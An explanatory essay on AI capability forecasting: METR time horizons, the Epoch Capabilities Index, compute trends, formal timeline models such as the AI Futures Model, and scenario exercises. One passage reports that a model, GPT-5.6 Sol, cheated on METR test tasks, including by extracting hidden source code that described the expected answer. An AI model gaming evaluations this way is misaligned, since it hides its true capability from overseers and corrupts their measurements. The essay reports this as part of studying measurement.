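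The 16-hour figure is also a lower bound, at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure when it tested the model. If the true figure was 32 hours, every number in the first row falls by one doubling time. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of $k$, the date moves by $d \times \log_2 k$ months, where $d$ is the doubling time in months. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves the date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so it matters more when the target is further away.

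A ministry that wants to leave a system unsupervised may need 99% success. Extending Mythos Preview's curve to that level gives a horizon of about four minutes. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would take almost four years to reach 167 hours. This is only an illustration, because nobody has checked the curve at 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result.

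In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made their own extrapolation, which gave a central date of mid-2029 for a 167-hour horizon at 50% success, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The four-month column now gives mid-2027, which is outside that interval. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the interval covered only measurement error and that a change in the trend was a larger source of uncertainty. They also said that if the 2024–2025 trend continued, there was about a 50% chance of reaching that horizon by the end of 2027. Policy staff who relied on the interval without those two warnings would have been misled within a year.

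### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR tests only some models and spends at least a week or two on each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more models by combining scores from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, so that the gap between the two best predicts the scores. This resembles METR's curve, except that the difficulties are estimated from the AI results instead of from how long tasks take humans. The index can compare two models that took different tests, provided other models' results link those tests.

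The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, so forecasters convert points into hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, that is three doublings, or one every four months. This agrees with the figure from METR's chart but adds little evidence, because people derived the rule from models METR had already measured. The rule is more useful for models METR hasn't tested. Todd applied it to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the best available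 models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

### Compute

Forecasters can also extrapolate trends in the resources used to build AI models. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. Companies order chips and build data centres well in advance, so outsiders can often predict this growth a year or two ahead. Sarma and colleagues count this trend among the evidence with real predictive value, because it follows from hardware economics and from investors risking their own money.

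Forecasting capability from compute is much harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity shows fairly directly what a company has gained from pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's figures, perplexity barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It has improved a great deal since.

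Over those same three years, METR's horizon went from a few minutes to several hours. Most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. An analyst watching only perplexity would have concluded that AI had stalled. The flat perplexity results might be partly an artefact, because OpenAI used little test text and the models split text into units differently. Even so, they are a good reason to be suspicious of any forecast that infers what models will be able to do directly from compute.

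### When the test breaks

Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum to tell better models apart. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, took 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. During that time, Epoch AI also had to publish a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

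A flawed benchmark can also make progress look slower than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so models may struggle to score far above 84% without cheating. The AI Digest's readers made a forecast for 2025 that was too high, but it may have been closer to AI's actual abilities than to its benchmark scores.

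SWE-bench Verified has also made progress look too fast. When Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from it, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, half of what their own tasks gave for similar models. They suspect that annotators underestimated how long its easiest tasks take, which would have made early models look worse than they were and later improvement look faster.

METR has too few long tasks to measure long time horizons precisely. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours on the *Time Horizon 1.1* tasks are unreliable. To time one 167-hour task, METR would have to pay a skilled person for a month, and it would want several people to try each of many such tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant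 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure".

Models also cheat on test tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

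Suppose a model honestly solves 40 out of 100 long tasks, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs, and 60% if they accept any correct answer. On a curve as gentle as Mythos Preview's, the difference between 40% and 60% changes the horizon by a factor of about 2.6. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a forecast of useful work. A security agency should probably look at the cheating separately, because finding a hole in a test environment is a capability it cares about.

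### Tidy tasks and real work

Tom objected that test tasks are tidier than real ones. Kwa and colleagues examined this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. This supports Ines only partly, because a computer could mark all of those tasks automatically, and METR's later work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

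The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

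AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend, but the horizons themselves are much shorter than the benchmark ones. If Todd is right about 30 to 40 hours on METR's scale, that is roughly 14 to 18 times the October figure. Most of the gap could reflect whose working time is measured, since OpenAI's researchers know their own code and METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

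Reliability is a bigger problem. The same rough fit shows the 80% horizon hardly growing between March and October, though four numbers are weak evidence. Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He argues that the gap is widening, and that forecasters should stop extending benchmark trends now that data on real work exist.

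He is right that these data deserve more attention than another benchmark score. But they have their own bias, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. As agents improve, people probably give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold the success rate down even while capability rises. Success rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

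A constant 33-fold gap would amount to five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at the four-month rate. If Naam is right that the gap is growing, adding a fixed delay cannot correct a benchmark forecast.

### A broader scale from the OECD

All these measures are weighted towards software and mathematics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to cover a wider range of abilities. Its *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) describes nine scales, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and the manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels, the fifth being roughly equivalent to human ability. Experts placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

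Five levels are too coarse to estimate a doubling time. A system might improve for years without leaving level 3, and the steps between levels needn't be equally hard. Expert ratings also take time to produce, and these describe systems that are now two years old. The indicators are more useful for identifying which trend a policy depends on. A health ministry planning for care robots needs forecasts of manipulation and social interaction, and it can learn almost nothing about either from METR's chart.

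### Will the line stay straight?

The best argument for extrapolation is that it has worked for some time. METR's record time horizon rose from two seconds to 16 hours, almost 15 doublings, while developers changed their methods several times. People who trusted their judgement over the trend have often done worse, as in the persuasion tournament. Cotra's forecast was too low because she stayed close to the slower version of the trend. Large measurement errors also change the forecast dates less than one might expect. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, the 167-hour date would be 13 months later at the four-month rate.

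That argument supports short extrapolations better than long ones. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR didn't try fitting an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential and the data can't show where it will level off. The good fit is therefore not evidence against a future slowdown.

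There are reasons to expect a plateau eventually. Compute can't grow fourfold a year forever, because it would become unaffordable. Reinforcement learning may have given a temporary boost, since a company can only once go from spending very little of its training budget on it to spending most. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) warned that investors might lose patience or that researchers might have to change their basic approach. Chips would keep getting cheaper during a plateau, so progress could be explosive once it resumed, when governments had become less vigilant. So far, horizons have instead grown faster since he wrote. His advice to give regulators the staff and access to follow the field is sensible whether or not progress stalls.

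The trend may also be accelerating. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to see whether AI was speeding up AI research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

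Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

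The public models alone are consistent with a single jump in the trend when Mythos appeared, with the same slope before and after. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out and show a steeper line. The two readings give different dates. A single jump that doubled the time horizon would bring the 167-hour date forward by one doubling time, or four months at the four-month rate. A slope twice as steep would halve the remaining wait for 167 hours and for every longer time horizon.

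## Formal models of AI progress

A one-time jump in AI capabilities and a lasting acceleration have different causes, which a trend line fitted to past results leaves out. To build a formal model, a forecaster states what drives AI progress, specifies how strongly each driver affects the others, and calculates a date. A reader who disagrees with an assumption, for example because she expects chip production to slow in 2029, can change it and see how far the date moves, which may be very little.

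Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before, and its new algorithms need only a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown 50-fold.

### Biological anchors

Forecasters have long used the human brain to estimate how much compute AI will need. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when computers would match that rate. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents a newer model, calls this record surprisingly good by the standards of the time, though Moravec's first date was plainly wrong.

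Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated the compute needed to train, rather than run, a system like the brain. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She represented the training requirement as a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude, with a median of about $10^{35}$ FLOP according to Astral Codex Ten. For each year, she estimated the effective compute developers could afford by multiplying the money they would spend on one training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and the gain from better algorithms. The chance that transformative AI is feasible by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's affordable compute. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

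A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose the largest training run today amounts to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. Developers reach a requirement of $C$ after

$$t = \frac{\log\big(C / (5 \times 10^{26})\big)}{\log g}$$

years. These are the waiting times in years for three requirements under three growth paths:

| Requirement (FLOP) | 15-fold a year | 15-fold for three years, then 4-fold | 4-fold a year |
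|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{30}$ | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| $10^{33}$ | 5.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| $10^{36}$ | 7.9 | 12.6 | 15.4 |

In the first column, a requirement a million times larger delays the date by only five years. Suppose a forecaster puts a 25% chance on the requirement being below $10^{30}$, 50% on its being below $10^{33}$ and 75% on its being below $10^{36}$. She has almost no idea how much compute AI needs, yet if growth stays at 15-fold, the middle half of her distribution runs only from about three to eight years ahead. At 4-fold growth, each extra factor of ten adds 1.7 years instead of 0.85, so the same uncertainty about the requirement spreads the middle half over about a decade.

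Growth of 15-fold a year is close to what some forecasters assume for the present. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines 2.6-fold growth in compute with a fivefold gain in software efficiency, or 13-fold in total. Companies may run short of money, chips, electricity or researchers, so METR's model assumes that compute growth slows after 2029 and that research staff growth falls from 100% a year to 10%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect both to slow. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

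The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's result depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that there is nothing wrong with a forecast that depends on one important number. But readers who see a long report with many parameters may mistakenly assume that its conclusion depends on all of them.

### When AI helps with the research

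In Cotra's model, AI had no effect on how fast AI improved. Tom Davidson, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added that effect in 2023. In his model, impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI also does a growing share of the research on software and chips. He estimated how much effective compute would have to increase to get from an AI that could do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to one that could do all of it. His range was one to nine orders of magnitude, with most weight around four.

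Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation that shows how strong the research effect could be. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. By the time AGI arrives, the easy improvements have gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But the computers that trained the AGI can run about 100 million copies of it, even if the developer gives only a tenth of their capacity to research. If each copy did the work of one human researcher, the next doubling would take about two weeks. (The quoted version says about a month.)

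Whether progress goes on accelerating depends on two opposing effects. More efficient software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, but ideas also become harder to find. METR's model expresses the second effect in a standard way. If $S$ is software efficiency and $R$ is research effort, then

$$\frac{S'}{S} = R\,S^{-\beta},$$

where $S'$ is the rate at which efficiency rises and a larger $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Now suppose AI does the research, so that effort rises with efficiency as $S^{\lambda}$. The growth rate is then proportional to $S^{\lambda - \beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every doubling takes less time than the one before. If it is smaller, the loop fades unless the company keeps adding chips or people.

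For example, suppose efficiency doubles in a year, and this doubles research effort. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much work, it will take nine months. If it needs three times as much, it will take 18 months.

Bottlenecks lower $\lambda$, because a million AI programmers achieve little while they wait for a training run to finish. Davidson represented this with a formula that economists use for machines replacing workers. In a simple version with two equally important inputs, AI labour $A$ and everything it can't quickly replace, such as chips, $B$, research output is

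$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}B^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Davidson set $\rho$ at −0.5, the value he thought best fitted the most similar economic cases. If both inputs start at 1, a hundredfold increase in AI labour then raises output about 3.3-fold, and no amount of AI labour can raise it more than fourfold. With $\rho$ at zero, the same increase would raise output tenfold, and there would be no ceiling. Much of the dispute over whether AI progress will accelerate explosively or be held back by a shortage of computing power is therefore about the value of $\rho$.

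Davidson's best guess was human-level AI in 2043, about three years after AI could do 20% of human work, and superintelligence within another year. His model has 16 main parameters and about 50 additional ones. Most changes to them moved the date without removing the acceleration, although the model's "conservative" settings removed it. Davidson had guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034. In the year he published, Astral Codex Ten already thought that date was far too late. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, the AI Futures Project finds that his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

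Epoch AI's GATE model estimates the compute requirement in a similar way but also follows the effects of automation through the wider economy. AI that does more of the world's work can raise output, and a richer economy can pay for more chips and research. GATE can therefore be used to study whether AI could finance its own growth. A model that takes future compute as an input can't be used for this, because its author has to assume the answer. With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. According to the AI Futures Project, neither GATE's designers nor Davidson claims to model the period after full automation of AI research well.

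### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project released a model to replace the ones behind its widely read scenario, *AI 2027*. The designers started with METR's 80% time horizon rather than a comparison of computers with brains, and asked how long that horizon would have to be before an AI could take over a company's coding.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, which the group defines as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when this will arrive, the group extends the time-horizon trend, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, for the help AI gives to research, and for the possibility that later doublings are easier or harder than earlier ones.

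The second stage concerns research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which would make even the best human researchers at the company unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. Progress may speed up until AI approaches the limits of intelligence, or it may slow down until more compute is available.

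An explosion is less likely in the December model than in the earlier one. With the earlier model's median settings, each doubling of the speed of AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December model, each would take 1.2 times as long if better research taste were the only thing driving progress. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months at the earlier model's ratio and 45 months at the December model's. The December model's actual simulations run faster than the 45-month figure suggests because they also add compute. In 38% of them, taste alone was enough to make successive doublings shorter.

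The model has 33 parameters by METR's count. Its designers say that only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They run the model many times with different values, take the spread of resulting dates as its forecast, and then adjust that forecast by judgement. In December, co-designer Eli Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. His final distribution put 10% on dates before mid-2027 and 10% on dates after 2085, so the difference between a median of 2031 and one of 2032 is small compared with his uncertainty.

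### Why the modellers' dates moved

The new model initially put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. In one comparison using median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting the compute needed for experiments added another, and changes to other estimates added the last.

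Part of the change came from correcting mistakes. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so doubling research effort would double the growth rate forever. It also had a bug. The designers said these improvements changed their views more than any new evidence about AI. Readers couldn't have found the first mistake by trying different inputs, because it was in the equations.

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update added new models and METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had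 impressed him.

A simple exponential calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of each change. The record 80% time horizon that April was 1.5 hours. Reaching three years of full-time work, about 6,000 hours, would take 12 doublings, and reaching one year would take 10.4. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, the wait is 66 months for the three-year requirement and 57 for the one-year requirement. If it doubles every four months, the wait for the one-year requirement falls to 42 months. The lower requirement therefore shortens the wait by about nine months, and the faster doubling shortens it by another 15. The requirement still has less evidence behind it than the doubling time, because nobody has seen an AI replace a coding staff and then measured its time horizon.

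Forty-two months from April 2026 is late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's date. His date is earlier partly because he expects each doubling to take less time than the last. He argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make the time horizon infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Starting from a doubling time of four months, the wait falls from 42 months to about 27 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and rises to about 68 if each takes 10% more. METR's Thomas Kwa, who led the original time-horizon study, found that varying only the change in doubling time could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

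The AI Futures Project accepted much of this in August 2026. It wrote that it didn't know which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed, $u - 1$, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If current uplift is only 1.2, the upper end of what a METR study found, reaching an automated coder takes 33 months. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, it takes 13 months. METR thought its own figure was too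 low, and the method's designers suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post asked how any speed-up could show that programmers had become unnecessary. The reply under the post was that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing all of it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the last few tasks resemble the earlier ones. In METR's simple model, if AI does a fraction $f$ of the work almost instantly, the speed-up is $1/(1-f)$. At a speed-up of 20, people still do 5% of the original work, and that 5% could be what companies find hardest to hand over. Other readers doubted the revenue method, since adoption or generous financing can raise sales while capability stays the same.

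The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The August post also states that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. An official who expects governments or companies to slow development should therefore give a later date than the model's, even if she accepts every input.

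### The November revision

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, was the model's first serious test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates implied AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive set.

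Making software improve 1.7 times as fast would take a much larger increase in research labour, because research also needs compute for experiments. In METR's simple model, research labour has an exponent of at most 0.35, so AI would have to multiply that labour at least 4.5-fold to produce the speed-up ($4.5^{0.35} \approx 1.7$). The same model had assumed a gain of between 1.3 and 2 for January.

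All the contributors to the November update now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone is harder than the automated coder in the earlier forecasts, yet its date is earlier, so the change is larger than a comparison of the years suggests.

To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of those produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, three months after the post. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates were later. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

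The February figure deserves little trust. If an observation falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's results, the true parameter values may be unusual, or the model may be wrong. Filtering the simulations accounts only for the first possibility. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The observation is also uncertain. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

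In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks the new dates have moved in the right direction but too far, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also asks why people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

Naam estimates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times what AI achieves reliably on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. If task lengths double every four months, correcting an error that large would delay the forecast by more than two years. Using uplift instead of time horizons partly answers his objection, because uplift concerns real work. But the uplift figures come largely from surveys and judgement, while Naam uses records of what the systems completed.

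### Are the models only opinions with equations?

Astral Codex Ten suggests that every such model ends up matching what its author already found believable. This can happen without dishonesty, because a modeller with dozens of uncertain inputs who gets an absurd date will reconsider some of them, and will probably stop when the date looks sensible. Davidson's model adds an accelerating effect to Cotra's, so it should have given an earlier date than hers. His date of 2043 was earlier than her original 2052, but by the time he published she had moved to 2040. His estimate of a three-year transition from 20% to 100% of human work is less suspect, Astral Codex Ten argues, because there was no popular opinion for it to match.

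The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased when they chose inputs. They say they tried not to look at the results first, except that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. Their main defence is that everyone who forecasts AI relies on guesses, and a model at least lets others see and change them. In December 2025 the model gave later dates than Kokotajlo's intuition, and he mostly followed the model, which also counts against the charge of tuning. If METR is right about Anthropic, his intuition was more accurate than the model.

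Few formal models of AI progress are checked independently. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the central assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with outcomes, as researchers do in climate modelling. They say these outsiders should not belong to the organisations whose futures they are forecasting.

Kwa's simple model from February 2026 has eight parameters, doesn't use time horizons, and assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research. It still gives 99% automation in about 2032. The two inputs that matter most are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more of the work. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results mostly hold in a simpler model. But he built his version in about 15 hours, based it on the AI Futures Model, and took his inputs from other models and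 from asking around. It is therefore stronger evidence that simple equations are enough than that the inputs are right.

He also doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because it describes AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. He nevertheless thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless somebody deliberately slows AI or progress stalls. He thinks a stall would require that compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn money into performance. His own model already assumes the slower growth in compute and staff, so a sceptic has to argue only for the other two conditions.

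## Scenarios and policy exercises

Scenario planners write several plausible futures, test a plan against each, and look for the assumptions the plan depends on. Unlike modellers, they do not try to work out when a capability will arrive. Royal Dutch Shell pioneered the method, and the method's advocates say it kept managers from freezing during the oil crisis of the 1970s, because they had already thought about such a shock.

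After planners use scenarios to find the futures in which a plan fails, forecasts are still useful for judging how likely those futures are. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, therefore recommends using scenarios partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

### Two axes and four futures

A common method takes two uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combines them into four futures. In June 2017 Brundage tried it in Oxford with 11 people, most of them already involved in debates about AI. One participant presented a list of technical and social uncertainties, and the group looked for ones that were important, hard to predict and open to influence. They chose whether states and companies would develop AI cooperatively or competitively, and how far governments and others would treat AI as a security matter (securitisation), for instance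 by classifying research or controlling exports.

Small groups then sketched a future for each combination:

| | Cooperative | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Securitised** | "AI Arms Control": fear of malware and of attacks by small groups brings governments and big technology firms together | No name given: cyber-conflict, drone warfare, nationalised companies, export controls and strong surveillance |
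| **Not securitised** | "Nice Happy-Clappy World": firms compete on products but share research, as physicists do at CERN | "The Market for AI": investors lead, and firms automate whatever they can collect data about |

While choosing the axes, the participants noticed that people often treat these two questions as one. Governments that see AI as a security matter need not race each other, since they can cooperate on security, as they do in arms control. Companies can also compete fiercely without anybody classifying their research.

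The distinction matters when testing a plan. Suppose a ministry intends to follow AI progress by reading published papers and consulting academics. That would work in both unsecuritised futures and fail in both securitised ones, whether or not countries compete, so the ministry should worry more about secrecy than rivalry.

Neither axis was about what AI systems can do, so the exercise was better at showing who might control AI than which capabilities to prepare for. Intelligence agencies mattered most in some futures, and companies or academics in others. The group also spent so long choosing the axes that it never developed the futures beyond collections of notes.

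Brundage had expected the one-day scenario workshop to make participants less confident in their predictions, but their average confidence barely changed, from 58.75 before to 58.59 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 100. The group was too small to rule out an effect. Some participants said they had begun to consider a wider range of futures.

He also checked whether two influential policy documents covered the risks his group had discussed. Neither the White House's 2016 report on AI nor a 2017 paper by the legal scholar Ryan Calo contained the word "terrorist", and they mentioned crime only in connection with criminal justice and war crimes. A word search is a crude test, and both documents briefly discussed cybersecurity, but the result suggests that malicious use had received little attention.

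### From four futures to 512

Two axes leave out most of what worries policymakers, but with more axes the number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues considered 14 factors, whose possible values combine into 15,116,544 futures. The researchers used expert forecasts and a computer to reduce these to four.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, relied more on its own judgement when it built a set of advanced-AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions, then removed those that mainly act through other factors or follow from them. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan matters largely because it would disrupt chip supplies and increase rivalry, and job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

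The team gave each of the nine remaining factors a yes-or-no definition, which makes $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as a yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Other factors concern safeguards against misuse, US–China rivalry and an international safety agreement.

The team then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of the total, or 128 futures. One pair the team discarded as unrealistic was an all-out government race between the United States and China without automated AI research. That political judgment is contestable, and it greatly affects which futures readers see.

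The team also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It judged misuse to be more relevant to policy, though it didn't think these futures were unlikely. The share of scenarios that contain a disaster therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of one. The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

The team grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines and drafted them year by year. Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented, and some of their criticism changed the results. For example, the team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, and in response it added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

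The finished scenarios include numbers that readers can compare with events. On RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research tasks, the team started from a score of 0.75 in 2024. It assumed each gain would be about 0.05 to 0.1 where progress was gradual and 0.2 to 0.25 where it was fast. Its fastest scenario, Take-off, reached 1.21 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the actual result at 1.13, much closer to Take-off than to a plateau. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI started from 0.60.

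Governments have begun similar work. The British government's AI scenarios for 2030 combined several factors in this way, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, which published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*. Foresight usually relies on collaborative methods to bring out different perspectives, according to an OECD working paper cited by the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre also cites a literature review that found no standard framework for using foresight in technology governance. Without one, two agencies could build very different sets of scenarios from the same facts and have no agreed way to tell which was better.

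### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has people act out a decision instead of reading about one. Its researchers adapted "The Day After", an exercise format RAND had previously used to study nuclear proliferation, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Rich Girven, who works on the AGI series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

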